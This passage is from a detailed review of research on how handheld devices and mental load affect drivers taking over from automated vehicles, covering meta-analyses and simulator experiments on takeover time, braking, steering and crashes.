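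This figure is not the effect of mental load, as the following profiles on the five points that Shi and Bengler coded show. The first three are examples from Shi and Bengler, and the last applies their rules to a spoken 2-back.

| | Verbal memory | Visual memory | Spatial memory | Deliberate control | Recall of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Tetris | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
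| Listening to music | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Spoken 2-back | yes | no | no | yes | no |

Tetris matches driving on all five points, while the 2-back differs from driving on three and music on four. By this measure, music should delay a driver more than the 2-back does, although almost anyone would find the 2-back far more demanding. The measure captures what kind of thinking a task needs. Even if that has only a small effect, the amount of thinking could have a large or a small one.

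*Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), a later and larger meta-analysis, covers 42 papers and sorts tasks by whether they make visual, auditory, motoric or mental demands. Tasks with visual and mental demands lengthened takeover times, and tasks that also had motoric demands lengthened them more, which again suggests that occupying the hands slows takeovers. But both groups of tasks were mentally demanding, so comparing them can't show the effect of mental load. The "motoric" category also combines holding a device with operating it, and only one of the two mattered in Zhang and colleagues' data.

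*Towards computational simulations of behavior during automated driving take-overs*, an earlier review by McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, reached similar conclusions. According to Kusch and Frank's summary, it found that demands on the hands greatly lengthened takeovers, but the results for mental demands were mixed.

The main dissent is a 2026 review of 100 articles by Liang and colleagues, who write that tasks tend to lengthen takeovers, "especially cognitively demanding" ones. They did not pool the results, and the table they refer to gives examples from three studies. In one, a phone conversation added an average of 0.15 seconds, and no more in dense traffic than in light. In another, drivers on the phone took over about 0.2 seconds later than drivers watching a video, but the table does not record whether they were holding the phone. In the third, all the drivers were reading. These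 examples are too few, and too unclear about whether drivers' hands were occupied, to outweigh the pooled results.

### What the pooled results show about takeover quality

All the results so far concern how soon drivers acted, and there is much less evidence on how well they acted. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, reviewed 36 simulator papers. All of them reported takeover times, but only nine reported a time to collision and eight a crash rate. Nobody crashed in four of those eight, and crash rates in the other four ranged up to 60 per cent.

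Soares and colleagues looked for patterns by grouping similar experimental conditions. Conditions with simple situations, no task and a basic simulator had shorter takeover times and fewer crashes. Because those three features occurred together, the analysis cannot separate the effect of having no task from the effect of an easy situation.

Weaver and DeLucia (2020) pooled 51 experiments on Level 3 automation in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, which provides the widest evidence on takeover quality. They conclude that non-driving tasks make takeovers worse, particularly tasks whose demands overlap with those of driving, as multiple resource theory predicts.

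Kusch and Frank describe these results in more detail. Visual tasks brought drivers closer to the obstacle before they avoided it, and tasks for both eyes and hands brought them closer still. Tasks for the hands barely affected takeover time but tended to go with more collisions, which is odd if occupied hands matter mainly by causing delay. The small effect on time may be partly because Weaver and DeLucia did not separate held devices from mounted ones. If holding a device delays drivers but operating one does not, combining the two would make the average delay smaller. The extra collisions could come from drivers who steered with something still in their hands, but no pooled result tests this.

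The evidence for the role of overlapping demands is also weaker than Weaver and DeLucia's conclusion suggests. According to Kusch and Frank, the test of whether overlap changed a task's effect was not statistically significant.

Kusch and Frank had also done a smaller meta-analysis, which they did not publish separately because Weaver and DeLucia's had already appeared. It combined nine simulator studies with 463 participants and covered only one measure, the smallest time to collision. Having a task shortened this by 1.09 seconds on average, so a driver who would otherwise come within 3 seconds of hitting the obstacle would come within about 1.9. The standardised effect was 0.33, with a 95 per cent range from 0.03 to 0.63, so the true effect could be anything from negligible to substantial. Nine studies were too few to compare types of task.

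The pooled results are good evidence that non-driving tasks reduce the quality of takeovers, and some evidence that they do so by occupying the driver's eyes. The results don't include a separate estimate of mental load's effect on quality comparable to the estimates for takeover time.

*Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (Gold, Happee and Bengler, 2017) pooled individual takeovers instead of the averages that papers report. It used 753 takeovers from the group's own simulator experiments to build models of takeover time, minimum time to collision, braking and crash probability. When checked against 729 takeovers from five other experiments, the models predicted braking moderately well and the other three measures well.

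Time budget, traffic density and previous practice at taking over had strong effects in these models. The non-driving task explained only a small part of the differences between takeovers, and Zhang and colleagues report that this held for both its physical and its mental load. Soares and colleagues report that at least some tasks were associated with a longer time to collision, which is safer.

This is probably the best pooled evidence that mental load does little harm. The drivers all faced the same kind of emergency, two crashed vehicles blocking their lane, so differences between emergencies cannot have hidden the effect of the task. The outcomes include crashes and near misses as well as times. But a blocked lane is only one of the situations in which a car might hand over control, so the result may not apply to others. Physical load also had a small effect, so dismissing mental load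 on this evidence would mean dismissing physical load too, which would contradict the large delays that Zhang and colleagues found for held devices. Both findings could be right if physical load in these experiments consisted mostly of operating things, which made no difference in Zhang and colleagues' data.

### Does "no average effect" mean that mental load does not matter?

A correlation of −0.05 between high mental load and takeover time is not enough to conclude that drivers may think about whatever they like.

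One issue is that a yes-or-no code captures holding a phone fairly well, but mental load comes in degrees. Zhang and colleagues coded load as high if the task needed working memory, as an n-back does, and as normal otherwise, so a 1-back and a 3-back count as equal. Such crude coding usually makes a real relationship look weaker than it is.

More than half of the conditions with high mental load also involved a visual task. The table of averages lists 128 high-load conditions but only 61 in which the task left the eyes free, so at least 67 of the high-load conditions must have combined the two demands. The evidence on mental load alone therefore comes from 61 conditions at most.

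Another problem is that the correlation of −0.05 compares drivers doing high-load tasks with a mixed group, some doing other tasks and some doing none. Many of the other tasks involved holding a device, which slows takeovers, so the high-load group seems fast by comparison. The high-load group was 0.14 seconds slower than drivers who had no task.

That difference is small and imprecise. If every condition is treated as an independent measurement, the spread of the averages gives a 95 per cent range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5 seconds. The true range is wider because conditions from the same study resemble one another. The data are therefore compatible with both no effect and a half-second delay, which is about the delay associated with holding a device in the mixed model.

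Kusch and Frank make the general point that a non-significant result, even in a meta-analysis, is not enough to show that there is no effect. They recommend equivalence tests, in which researchers choose the largest delay they would ignore, perhaps 0.2 seconds, and then check whether all plausible values lie within that limit. A range from −0.2 to 0.5 seconds would fail. The mixed model might have given a more precise estimate, since it allows for differences in urgency, but the published table leaves out the features that Zhang and colleagues removed. Readers therefore cannot tell how large an effect the non-significant result for mental load left possible.

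### Fast responses that go wrong

The focus on takeover time matters more for mental load than for holding a device, because a driver under mental load may take the wheel promptly and only then work out what to do.

In Kusch and Frank's own simulator experiment, drivers planned delivery routes on a screen during some automated drives and had no task during others. They pressed the takeover button after an average of 2.51 seconds with the task and 2.41 without it, a difference that was not significant. But after planning routes, they were less likely to recall the speed limit that had applied during the takeover. This is only tentative evidence about mental load, because the effect was weak and the task also occupied the eyes and hands. Still, this experiment would count as showing no effect in a meta-analysis of takeover times.

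Average takeover times also leave out the worst failures because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a driver who never responds has no takeover time. The missing drivers could include some who were too deep in thought to react and others who crashed while looking for somewhere to put a tablet, so leaving them out does not automatically favour either predictor. But holding a device has a large effect on the average even without these drivers, whereas the effect of mental load might appear mainly among them.

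### An average over simple and complex situations

The claim that mental load matters more in complex traffic is about an interaction, meaning that the effect of one thing depends on another. A single average cannot test it. In 29 per cent of the conditions that Zhang and colleagues could classify, the driver had to take other road users into account. Suppose that mental load speeds up takeovers by 0.2 seconds when there are none, because it keeps a bored driver alert, and slows them by 0.5 seconds when there are some. The average effect would then be

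0.71 × (−0.2) + 0.29 × 0.5 = 0.003 seconds

In this example, mental load would affect every takeover, but the average effect would be zero. The numbers are invented, and no pooled result suggests that the real effects cancel exactly. But they could be hard to detect even if they don't. If load made no difference without other road users and added 0.5 seconds with them, the average delay would be 0.15 seconds, which is well within the uncertainty of the data.

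Zhang and colleagues graded the response each situation required from simple (keeping the car in its lane on a straight road) to complex (having to decide whether to brake or steer). Complex responses averaged 2.66 seconds and simple ones 3.43. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to urgency, because researchers who set a complex problem usually made it urgent as well. If comparing results between studies can make complexity appear to speed drivers up, a correlation near zero for mental load is weak evidence that load has no effect.

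The mixed model handles this better. In it, having to consider other road users lengthens the takeover by 20 per cent, from 2.15 to 2.58 seconds in the earlier example. But the model has no term for how traffic interacts with mental load or with holding a device. Because it uses logarithms, its effects multiply, so holding a device adds 0.56 seconds when there are no other road users to consider and 0.67 seconds when there are. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether real drivers show this difference.

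## Experiments on holding and operating a device

The pooled studies estimate that holding a device delays takeover by 0.5 to 1.3 seconds, but the drivers who held one often differed from the others in other ways too. A cleaner test is to give people the same task on a screen fixed to the car and on one they hold. Wandtner, Schömig and Schmidt (2018) made this comparison with 30 drivers in *Effects of Non-Driving Related Task Modalities on Takeover Performance*. Wandtner's doctoral thesis, *Non-driving related tasks in highly automated driving* (2018), describes it in detail.

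### The same sentence, spoken or typed

The drivers sat in a simulator while the car drove itself along a motorway at 120 km/h. They repeated sentences of five or six words in four versions of the task. In the first, they heard a sentence and said it back, a little like a hands-free call. In the second and third, they read it from a tablet on the centre console and either said it aloud or typed it. In the fourth, they typed it on a tablet they were holding. Every driver did all four versions and also drove with no task, in an order that varied from driver to driver.

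Each stretch ended with a takeover request because broken-down cars blocked the road just beyond a hilltop. The time budget was six seconds. Overtaking cars filled the left lane, so the driver had to brake, starting an emergency stop within four seconds to avoid a crash.

Drivers took significantly longer to get a hand to the wheel when they were holding the tablet than in any other condition. When the tablet was mounted, typing on it did not delay them significantly more than reading aloud from it. The delay therefore came mainly from holding the device, and typing added little, as the pooled studies also suggest.

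| Task | Rated effort (1 to 15) | Collisions in 30 takeovers | Drivers who braked before touching the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No task | not rated | 4 | 3 |
| Heard and spoken | 3.3 | 1 | 2 |
| Read from mounted tablet, spoken | 4.0 | 4 | 5 |
| Typed on mounted tablet | 7.3 | 4 | 5 |
| Typed on held tablet | 7.1 | 7 | 9 |

In the last two rows, drivers read and typed the same kind of sentence and rated the tasks about equally demanding, so mental load can hardly explain the difference between them. But moving the tablet from the console to the hands also changes where drivers look and how they sit, so the comparison measures the combined effect of holding the tablet and these changes in gaze and posture.

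The results for braking are weaker. Drivers tended to brake later when their task involved the tablet, and latest when they were typing, but no two conditions differed significantly after Wandtner corrected for multiple comparisons. The minimum time to collision was significantly shorter with the held tablet than with the spoken task, but no other pair of conditions differed significantly. Drivers braked equally hard whatever they had been doing, so those who came closer to a crash had mostly started braking later. The difference between seven collisions and four is suggestive, but with 30 takeovers in each condition it could easily be due to chance.

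Holding the tablet probably interfered less with braking than with taking the wheel, because drivers don't need their hands to brake. With the tablet in hand, 9 of the 30 drivers pressed the brake pedal before they touched the wheel. Only five laid the tablet on the passenger seat before taking over, while 12 dropped it onto their thighs and 13 kept it in one hand and steered with the other. They could manage this way because the emergency required them to brake in a curve but not to swerve.

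All the averages also come from drivers who met the same emergency five times in an hour. Eleven of the 20 collisions happened the first time. Drivers generally braked later that time, and those whose task involved the tablet braked latest, though only six drivers had each task at that point. Someone surprised by a first takeover request may therefore lose more time than these drivers did on average.

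### What happens when the tablet locks

For half of the drivers, a lockout switched off the task as soon as the takeover request sounded. In the tablet tasks, these drivers got their hands to the wheel sooner than drivers whose tablet stayed on. But they did not brake sooner, and they crashed about as often. Six of the 15 drivers with the lockout had at least one collision, compared with five of the 15 without it.

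Wandtner's explanation is that drivers without the lockout had mostly stopped typing by themselves. Of the 15 people in that group, 11 gave up typing on the held tablet for good when the request came, and the other four resumed only after braking. Ten of the 15 continued the spoken task throughout. The drivers were therefore already dropping the tasks that interfered most, so a lockout, which also leaves the tablet in the driver's hands, could not help them much more.

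Even the earlier hand movement may not be due to the lockout itself. In the lockout group, the takeover request also appeared on the tablet, where the driver was looking, while the other group got it only from the dashboard and a chime. A message on the tablet without a lockout might have worked equally well, but the experiment did not test this.

Drivers rated the lockout 13.9 out of 15 for acceptance, but it interrupted sentences they were copying out for an experimenter, which few people would mind losing. They might mind more if they lost a half-written message to a friend. Regulators can require lockouts on built-in screens, but a car can't switch off a printed book or a phone it isn't connected to. Wandtner gave this limitation as one reason for leaving the lockout out of his later designs.

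### Where the time goes

A driver using a tablet has to stop using it, put it down and move their arms to the wheel. One attempt to time these steps separately is *Driver Response Times when Resuming Manual Control from Highly Automated Driving*, a simulator study by Zhang, Wilschut and colleagues of truck platooning, in which automated trucks follow one another closely. According to Wilschut (2019), 22 professional truck drivers took over after watching the road, after using a hand-held tablet and after sitting with their eyes closed. The researchers used video to divide each response into the time spent perceiving the request and the time spent moving. The eyes-closed condition is a useful comparison because a driver with closed eyes knows as little about the traffic as one absorbed in a tablet, but has nothing to put down.

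The 2017 experiment by Zeeb and colleagues can be used to estimate the steps for car drivers. Of the 95 participants, 16 had no task and the rest read a text on a tablet. About half of the readers held the tablet, and the others had it in a mount. Each driver faced two emergencies. In one, a gust of wind pushed the car sideways and the driver had to steer. In the other, a car cut in and slowed down, and the driver had to brake.

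| | No task | Mounted tablet | Held tablet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gust of wind:** eyes on road | not measured | 0.95 s | 1.32 s |
| Hands on wheel | 1.17 s | 1.48 s | 2.19 s |
| First steering | 1.98 s | 2.25 s | 2.80 s |
| Furthest from lane centre | 0.83 m | 0.97 m | 1.37 m |
| **Car cutting in:** eyes on road | not measured | 0.88 s | 1.14 s |
| Hands on wheel | 1.55 s | 1.58 s | 2.20 s |
| First braking | 2.83 s | 2.91 s | 3.13 s |
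| Closest to car ahead | 11.1 m | 11.0 m | 8.5 m |

In the gust, the time a driver with a held tablet took to reach the wheel divides up as follows:

2.19 s = 1.17 s (hearing the request and moving the arms) + 0.31 s (leaving the task) + 0.71 s (dealing with the tablet)

When the car cut in, the same subtraction gives 1.55, 0.03 and 0.62 seconds. In both emergencies, having to deal with the tablet delayed the hands by 0.6 to 0.7 seconds, but the results differ on whether leaving a mounted task adds any delay. These estimates are rough because they come from comparing groups of different people.

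Holding the tablet delayed drivers' hands more than their steering or braking. In the gust, drivers who held the tablet reached the wheel 0.71 seconds later than those with a mounted tablet, but started steering only 0.55 seconds later. When the car cut in, they reached the wheel 0.62 seconds later but braked only 0.22 seconds later, and the braking delay was not statistically significant. After touching the wheel in the gust, drivers who had held the tablet took another 0.61 seconds to start steering, compared with 0.77 seconds for those with the mounted tablet. The drivers who had held it had presumably worked out part of what to do while their hands were still busy, as the parallel model of takeovers predicts.

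People in a moving car show delays of a similar size. In *The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process*, Yang, Babayi Semiromi and colleagues (2021) put 14 drivers in a converted Land Rover on a test track, at up to 30 mph. Occasionally the car moved about 1.5 metres off its path and sounded a tone. Drivers took about 1.3 seconds to put their hands on the wheel when they had been watching the road, and between 1.9 and 2.6 seconds on average when they had been reading the news, watching videos, playing a game or answering a questionnaire on a tablet. The extra 0.6 to 1.3 seconds covers both leaving the task and dealing with the tablet, which together took about a second in the simulated gust.

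All four tasks used the same tablet, so any difference between them must come from something else. Drivers filling in the questionnaire had the shortest hand times. But drivers who had been filling it in or playing the game needed about 5.4 seconds to bring the car back to within 0.7 metres of its path, compared with 5.0 for those who had been reading, 4.7 for those watching videos and 4.2 for those with no task. Yang and colleagues attribute the longer times to greater mental demand.

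That may be right, but the game and the questionnaire also needed more tapping and kept drivers' eyes down for longer. People watching videos looked up at the road about every 37 seconds, while people answering the questionnaire looked up only about every two minutes. A motor in the steering wheel also helped drivers back onto the path, with a force that varied between trials. With only 14 drivers, a few chance differences in how much help they got could affect the results.

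### Steering suffers more than braking

Holding the tablet disturbed steering more than braking, as Zeeb and colleagues had expected. In the gust, drivers holding it drifted 0.4 metres further from the middle of the lane than those with the mounted tablet, and they came much closer to leaving the lane. When the car ahead braked, they ended up about 2.5 metres closer to it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

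But the two emergencies differed in how obvious they were, as well as in whether the driver needed her hands. A car cutting in is hard to misread, whereas a driver who feels a sideways push has to work out what is happening and how much to correct. Zeeb and colleagues acknowledge that they varied the manoeuvre and the kind of warning sign together. To separate their effects, an experiment would need an equally obvious event that calls for steering.

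Wandtner's last experiment included something close to that, a motorway lane that ended at the barriers of a construction site. His 36 drivers had to slow down and move left within six seconds of the request. Before it, they had been repeating sentences aloud on one occasion and typing them on a handheld tablet on another. This time Wandtner made the spoken sentences longer and the typed ones shorter, and drivers' ratings of the mental demand no longer differed significantly. They finished the lane change in an average of 5.5 seconds after speaking and 6.1 seconds after typing. They also braked harder after typing, with peaks of 5.3 m/s² compared with 4.3 m/s² after speaking.

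So a device can worsen a takeover even when it demands no more thought than the alternative. But typing on a held tablet occupies the eyes as well as the hands, and without a mounted tablet for comparison, this experiment could not show how much of the 0.6 seconds came from each.

### Harder thinking with the device already in hand

Few experiments vary both the device and the difficulty of the task, but Zeeb and colleagues did so in 2017. Half of the texts were for reading and half were for proofreading, which required the driver to find and read out spelling mistakes, roughly one in every 25 words. The table compares the two changes.

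| Change | First steering | First braking |
|---|---|---|
| From mounted to held tablet | 0.55 s later | 0.22 s later |
| From reading to proofreading | 0.27 s later | 0.08 s earlier |

Only the 0.55-second difference is statistically significant, which suggests that holding matters more than mental load. But reading and proofreading differed only modestly in mental load, with average ratings of 3.6 and 4.5, compared with 1.5 for no task. A task that filled the driver's working memory might have delayed steering more. The 0.27-second difference could also be a real effect that the experiment was too small to confirm.

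Wandtner raised the mental load further in an experiment with 14 drivers. They typed sentences on a handheld tablet, either as shown or with the letters of each word in alphabetical order, so that "drive" became "deirv". Alphabetizing raised ratings of mental demand from 6.2 to 11.1 out of 15, but drivers' hands reached the wheel no later. Braking was slowest after the alphabetical task, but the differences were small and the overall comparison, which included a spoken task, narrowly missed statistical significance.

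That roughly fits the parallel model, but with so few drivers, the braking result is only a hint.

### Typing an email and watching a film

In a 2016 experiment by Zeeb and colleagues, drivers who had been writing an email on a mounted screen took over no worse than those who had been watching a video on it. This suggests that working a device with the fingers isn't harmful in itself. The 79 drivers wrote an email, read the news, watched a video or did nothing while the car drove itself. Then the lane markings faded in a curve, the car requested a takeover, and a side wind started as soon as the automation was off.

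The content of the task did not significantly affect when drivers' hands reached the wheel, but it did affect takeover quality. Drivers who had been reading the news or watching the video strayed further from the middle of the lane, and the news readers also made the car lurch sideways more. Drivers who had been writing the email did not differ significantly from the group with no task on any measure, although people rated the email as the most distracting of the three tasks and the video as the least.

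Zeeb and colleagues suggest that a video makes people passive and holds their attention without a break, while someone writing an email pauses between sentences and may be more alert. They point out that this doesn't explain why the drivers with no task did best. That group was too small to conclude that writing emails is harmless. But together with Wandtner's result for the mounted tablet, the experiment makes it unlikely that finger work causes late takeovers.

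### How much of the delay is a choice

Drivers who take over late may have been able to do so sooner. TRL's *Other activities during conditional automation* (2021), a review by a British transport research organisation, found evidence that drivers use all the time they have before taking full control, sometimes to finish what they were doing. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* reports that drivers under no time pressure took much longer than earlier studies had suggested, and that those doing another task were slower and varied more. If drivers holding a phone are late only because they choose to finish a message, experiments that allow plenty of time will overstate how much the phone hampers them.

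There is good evidence of such behaviour. In the curve with the fading lane markings, drivers had four seconds before the automation switched itself off, and 37 per cent of them let it do so. The share was almost the same among drivers with no task to finish, who seem to have seen no reason to hurry. Among those who acted within the four seconds, the video watchers took 3.0 seconds and the drivers with no task took 1.9.

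Wandtner saw the same thing over a longer period when he gave 24 drivers a minute's notice of a takeover. Some took over almost at once, and the others just before the automated section ended. When a broken-down car was ahead, half of the drivers who were typing on a handheld tablet stopped within 15 seconds of the notice. Among 12 other drivers, who had only a small preview on the centre display, about 40 per cent were still typing when the takeover request came.

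Some drivers also continue with another task after taking over. In Wandtner's first experiment, drivers copied out text messages for a reward, and some takeover requests came just before a sharp bend. In most cases they kept typing after the request, and they finished about half of the messages they had started. The standard deviation of the car's position in its lane, a measure of how much it wandered, was 0.20 metres for drivers with no task, 0.23 metres for those who stopped typing at the request and 0.44 metres for those who continued. Nearly all of the extra wandering therefore occurred among drivers who kept typing. However, Wandtner compared these groups only afterwards, and careless drivers may be both more likely to keep typing and worse at bends.

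Drivers' choosing to delay explains less of the lateness in emergencies. When broken-down cars blocked the lane, nobody kept typing on the held tablet, yet drivers were still late to put their hands on the wheel. If they had been delaying because they had time to spare, they should have been slower when given more time. The drivers who typed sentences in alphabetical order and as shown had either six or eight seconds to take over, and they were not significantly later to take the wheel or brake with eight. However, Gold and colleagues did find later braking with seven seconds than with five, and 14 drivers are too few to settle the matter.

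There is a subtler kind of choice in the order in which drivers do things. In the gust of wind, the 12 drivers who put the tablet aside before taking over started steering after 3.43 seconds on average. The 23 who put it aside while taking over started after 2.54 seconds, and the four who took over first and dealt with the tablet later after 2.38. Suppose the 12 had been as quick as the 23. The average for everyone holding a tablet would then have been

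(35 × 2.54 + 4 × 2.38) ÷ 39 = 2.52 seconds

instead of 2.80. With the mounted tablet it was 2.25 seconds, so about half of the delay from holding the tablet came from the third of drivers who dealt with it first. When the car cut in, almost all of it did. The same calculation brings the average braking time down from 3.13 to 2.94 seconds, against 2.91 with the mounted tablet.

The calculation assumes that the 12 could have been as quick as the others, but they may have been slower people in general. It is also not obvious that they made a choice, since someone holding an expensive object may look for a safe place to put it without thinking. These drivers did worse for it, drifting 1.8 metres from the middle of the lane while the 23 drifted 1.2. A driver who drops the phone at once may lose little time, especially if she only has to brake, but many drivers don't drop it.

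A well-timed reminder can help when drivers choose to delay taking over. In one version of Wandtner's design, drivers who were still typing 30 seconds after the first notice got a second one. This happened six times, and each time the driver stopped typing and took over immediately.

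## Experiments with hands-free memory tasks

A driver on a hands-free call who takes over badly despite watching the road was probably thinking about the conversation. Researchers test this with memory tasks that drivers do by listening and speaking. These tasks seem to have little effect on how soon drivers brake for a slowing car ahead, but in several experiments they have delayed or weakened steering.

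### Braking for a slowing car

Goodridge and colleagues provide the most precise evidence on braking. They tested drivers in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds, travelling in the middle lane of a motorway at 70 mph. The simulated car had a Level 2 system, which drivers supervised with their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals. The 37 people in the analysis each made two drives of about 35 minutes, one while doing a 2-back task and one while only watching the road. According to a companion paper, *Pupillary dynamics during hands-off L2 driving and transitions of control*, the digits came through the car's speakers and drivers answered aloud, so the task left their hands and eyes free.

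The car requested a takeover after every two minutes of automated driving, ten times per drive. On four of those occasions, a car 25 metres ahead braked as the request sounded. On the other six, the road ahead was clear or the car ahead kept its speed, so a request did not always mean danger. Because the two cars started at the same speed, a driver who did nothing would hit the braking car after

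√(2 × distance ÷ deceleration) seconds

The car ahead slowed at either 5.55 or 2 m/s², which gives time budgets of 3 and 5 seconds.

The 2-back raised drivers' average rating of mental demand from 39 to 79, but it had no reliable effect on any of the measures in the table. The time budget, by contrast, affected almost all of them.

| Measure | No task, 3 s budget | No task, 5 s budget | Plausible change with the 2-back, 3 s budget |
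|---|---|---|---|
| First braking | 1.16 s | 1.28 s | 0.11 s sooner to 0.10 s later |
| Hands on wheel | 1.29 s | 1.43 s | 0.17 s sooner to 0.13 s later |
| Average deceleration | 3.22 m/s² | 1.70 m/s² | 0.77 m/s² gentler to 0.28 m/s² harder |
| Wandering within the lane | 0.36 m | 0.25 m | 0.1 m less to 0.1 m more |

The last column comes from 95 per cent credible intervals. Such an interval contains the true effect with 95 per cent probability, given the data and the researchers' statistical model. In this model, braking time consists of a fixed 0.457 seconds, the least that anyone needs to react, and a part that varies. With the short budget and no task, the varying part averages 1.156 − 0.457 = 0.699 seconds. The 2-back multiplies it by exp(b), and b probably lies between −0.167 and 0.132. The ends of the range are then

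0.699 × (exp(−0.167) − 1) = −0.11 seconds

0.699 × (exp(0.132) − 1) = 0.10 seconds

These figures are approximate because they treat the rest of the model as exactly known.

One other measure, drivers' average sideways acceleration, changed, but the direction depended on the time budget. It was lower after the 2-back with the short budget (0.21 m/s², against 0.26 without it) and higher with the long budget (0.26 against 0.21). Goodridge and colleagues suggest that when time was short, drivers who had been watching the road tried to swerve, while those under load braked instead. When there was more time, drivers under load may have decided late and then steered more sharply. But they didn't brake late, which makes a slow decision less likely. The differences are also tiny, and with five takeover measures, a pattern like this could easily appear in one of them by chance.

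### What the experiment could have missed

The plausible effects on braking all lie within 0.2 seconds of zero, a limit that researchers might set for an equivalence test. At 70 mph, a car travels about 3 metres in 0.1 seconds. With the long time budget, the best estimate is that drivers braked 0.06 seconds sooner after the 2-back. The estimates are this precise partly because every driver did both drives, so the researchers could compare each driver with themselves. The experiment comes close to showing that mental load does not delay the average driver's braking in this emergency.

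The result for lane keeping is much less informative. It is consistent with drivers wandering anywhere from 29 per cent less to 29 per cent more after the 2-back. A 29 per cent increase would be about as large as the effect of cutting the time budget from 5 seconds to 3, so the experiment has not shown that mental load is harmless to lane keeping.

Goodridge and colleagues also excluded collisions from the analysis, as well as takeovers in which the driver already had a hand on the wheel and responses that were too fast to be real. The 37 drivers met eight critical events each, 296 in all, but the results include only 241 takeovers. If the 2-back had made a few drivers miss the braking car altogether, the averages would not include their crashes.

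Load may make little difference in an emergency like this one. At 70 mph, a car covers 25 metres in 0.8 seconds, and Engström's meta-analysis of manual driving implied that load causes almost no delay at gaps that short. The result therefore agrees with the evidence from manual driving, but a driver following at a longer distance might still brake much later under load.

Drivers also had no chance to see the danger coming, because the car ahead braked at the same moment as the takeover request. On a real road, an attentive driver may notice traffic bunching up and move a foot towards the brake before anything happens. Sun and He (2025), as summarised by Goodridge and colleagues, found that mental load impaired this kind of anticipation in Level 2 driving, so drivers prepared later for hazards. An experiment that measures responses only after a sudden event can't detect this effect.

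However, in an experiment by Choi and colleagues (2020), drivers who took over faster reported higher mental load. The researchers suggested that the load had made these drivers more aware of possible danger, but they may instead have reported higher load because hurrying is itself demanding.

### A narrower view of the road

The 2-back had little effect on when drivers braked, but a large effect on where they looked beforehand. Goodridge and colleagues found that the standard deviation of drivers' side-to-side gaze during the last 30 seconds of automated driving was 10.0 degrees when they were only watching the road and 5.4 degrees when they were doing the 2-back. The credible interval for the reduction runs from 3.1 to 6.1 degrees, so there is little doubt the effect is real. Drivers doing the 2-back looked more at the middle of the road and less at their mirrors.

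The reduction was about twice as large as in earlier studies of manual driving. Goodridge and colleagues think this is because people look around more when the car is driving itself, so their gaze can narrow more.

In this experiment, a narrow gaze may have done no harm because the braking car was straight ahead. A driver who had to change lanes would have known less about the traffic coming up behind. The drivers did not need that information here, so their good braking times do not show that they understood the traffic around them.

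The narrowing of gaze may also have lasted into manual driving. In the 30 seconds after the takeover, drivers' gaze was on average 0.8 degrees less spread out if they had been doing the 2-back, but the credible interval runs from a reduction of 1.9 degrees to an increase of 0.3. Some drivers seemed to keep staring ahead while others recovered completely. Older drivers were more likely to keep the narrow gaze, though age explained only about 10 per cent of the variation between people.

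### Crashes after a spoken task

Goodridge and colleagues excluded collisions, but Louw, Madigan and colleagues (2017) counted them in *Were they in the loop during automated driving?* Their 75 drivers, in five groups of 15, supervised a Level 2 car in a Leeds simulator. The drivers received an alert that the system was uncertain, and three seconds later the car ahead braked so hard that they would hit it within another three seconds if they did nothing. The first time, 4 of the 15 drivers who had been doing a spoken n-back task crashed, compared with 5 of the 15 who had no task. The second time, nobody in either group crashed.

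These numbers are far too small to show that the task was safe. The crash rate was 7 percentage points lower with the task, but the 95 per cent range runs from about 39 points lower to 26 points higher. The other groups show how erratic such counts can be. When the researchers hid the road behind thick simulated fog until the alert, 7 of 15 drivers crashed, but only 2 of 15 did in a separate group that had both the fog and a quiz.

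The task was also a weak test of mental load. As Louw and colleagues describe it, drivers repeated aloud the last digit they had been given, which is a 0-back and takes almost no memory. It ended when the alert sounded, three seconds before the car ahead braked, so drivers had time to recover from whatever load it imposed. Drivers who had been doing the task were less likely than those with no task to look first at the middle of the road, but such differences between the groups disappeared within about two seconds.

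### Later and weaker steering

The effects of mental load have been clearer when drivers had to steer. In an experiment reported in *Cognitive Load During Automation Affects Gaze Behaviours and Transitions to Manual Steering* (Wilkie, Mole and colleagues, 2019), a simulated car drifted 2.5 metres towards the outside of a bend during ten seconds of automated driving. A tone signalled the driver to grip the wheel, and a second tone two seconds later marked the handover of control. The driver then had ten seconds to bring the car back to the middle of the road.

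The 20 drivers did this with no task and with two versions of a listening task, and they heard the same stream of letters each time. In one version, they pressed a button for two target letters and afterwards estimated how often each had occurred. In the other, they pressed it for a B only if the letter two places earlier had been a vowel. With no task, they could ignore the letters, so any difference came from what they had to do with them.

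Drivers under load corrected too little, turning the wheel less and staying further from the middle of the road. Their narrower gaze is unlikely to explain this, because load weakened steering just as much in trials where Wilkie and colleagues had drivers keep their eyes on a fixed point on the road ahead. Forgetting the instructions and failing to notice the drift are also unlikely explanations, since the drivers had clear warning and knew exactly what to do.

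Mole and colleagues found that mental load also delayed drivers' responses when the automation failed silently. Their 20 participants had to notice for themselves that the car was leaving its path, and those listening for letters responded 0.19 seconds later on average. By then the car was closer to the edge and needed a larger correction. After adjusting for this, their first turn of the wheel was about 12 per cent weaker than without the task, with a plausible range of 3 to 20 per cent. A simple comparison of how far drivers turned the wheel would have shown little difference, because the extra steering needed after a late response nearly cancelled out the reduction caused by load.

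A delay of 0.19 seconds sounds harmless, and only nine trials, or 0.25 per cent, ended with the car off the road. To estimate the risk more generally, Mole and colleagues built a model of how much time drivers have left when they take over. Suppose the car will leave the road two seconds after the failure if nobody acts. Without a task, the average driver in the model has

0.33 + 0.36 × 2 = 1.05 seconds

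left at the takeover. With the listening task, this falls to about 0.93 seconds. The average driver is safe either way, if half a second is enough to save the car, as Mole and colleagues assume. But people vary, both from one another and from one moment to the next, and load made their timing slightly more variable too. In the simulations, 1.3 per cent of these failures ended off the road without the task and 4.4 per cent with it. The exact figures depend on the half-second limit, and the predictions for individual drivers varied widely, but the model shows how a small shift in the average can make a rare failure several times more common.

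The setting was artificial. Participants drove at 18 mph along an empty bend in a simulator that didn't move, and each experienced almost 200 automation failures in about an hour. Mole and colleagues expect the risks to be higher on real roads, where failures come as a surprise. They also suggest that the effect of load might shrink as drivers get used to taking over from failing automation, though few will experience enough failures to get much practice.

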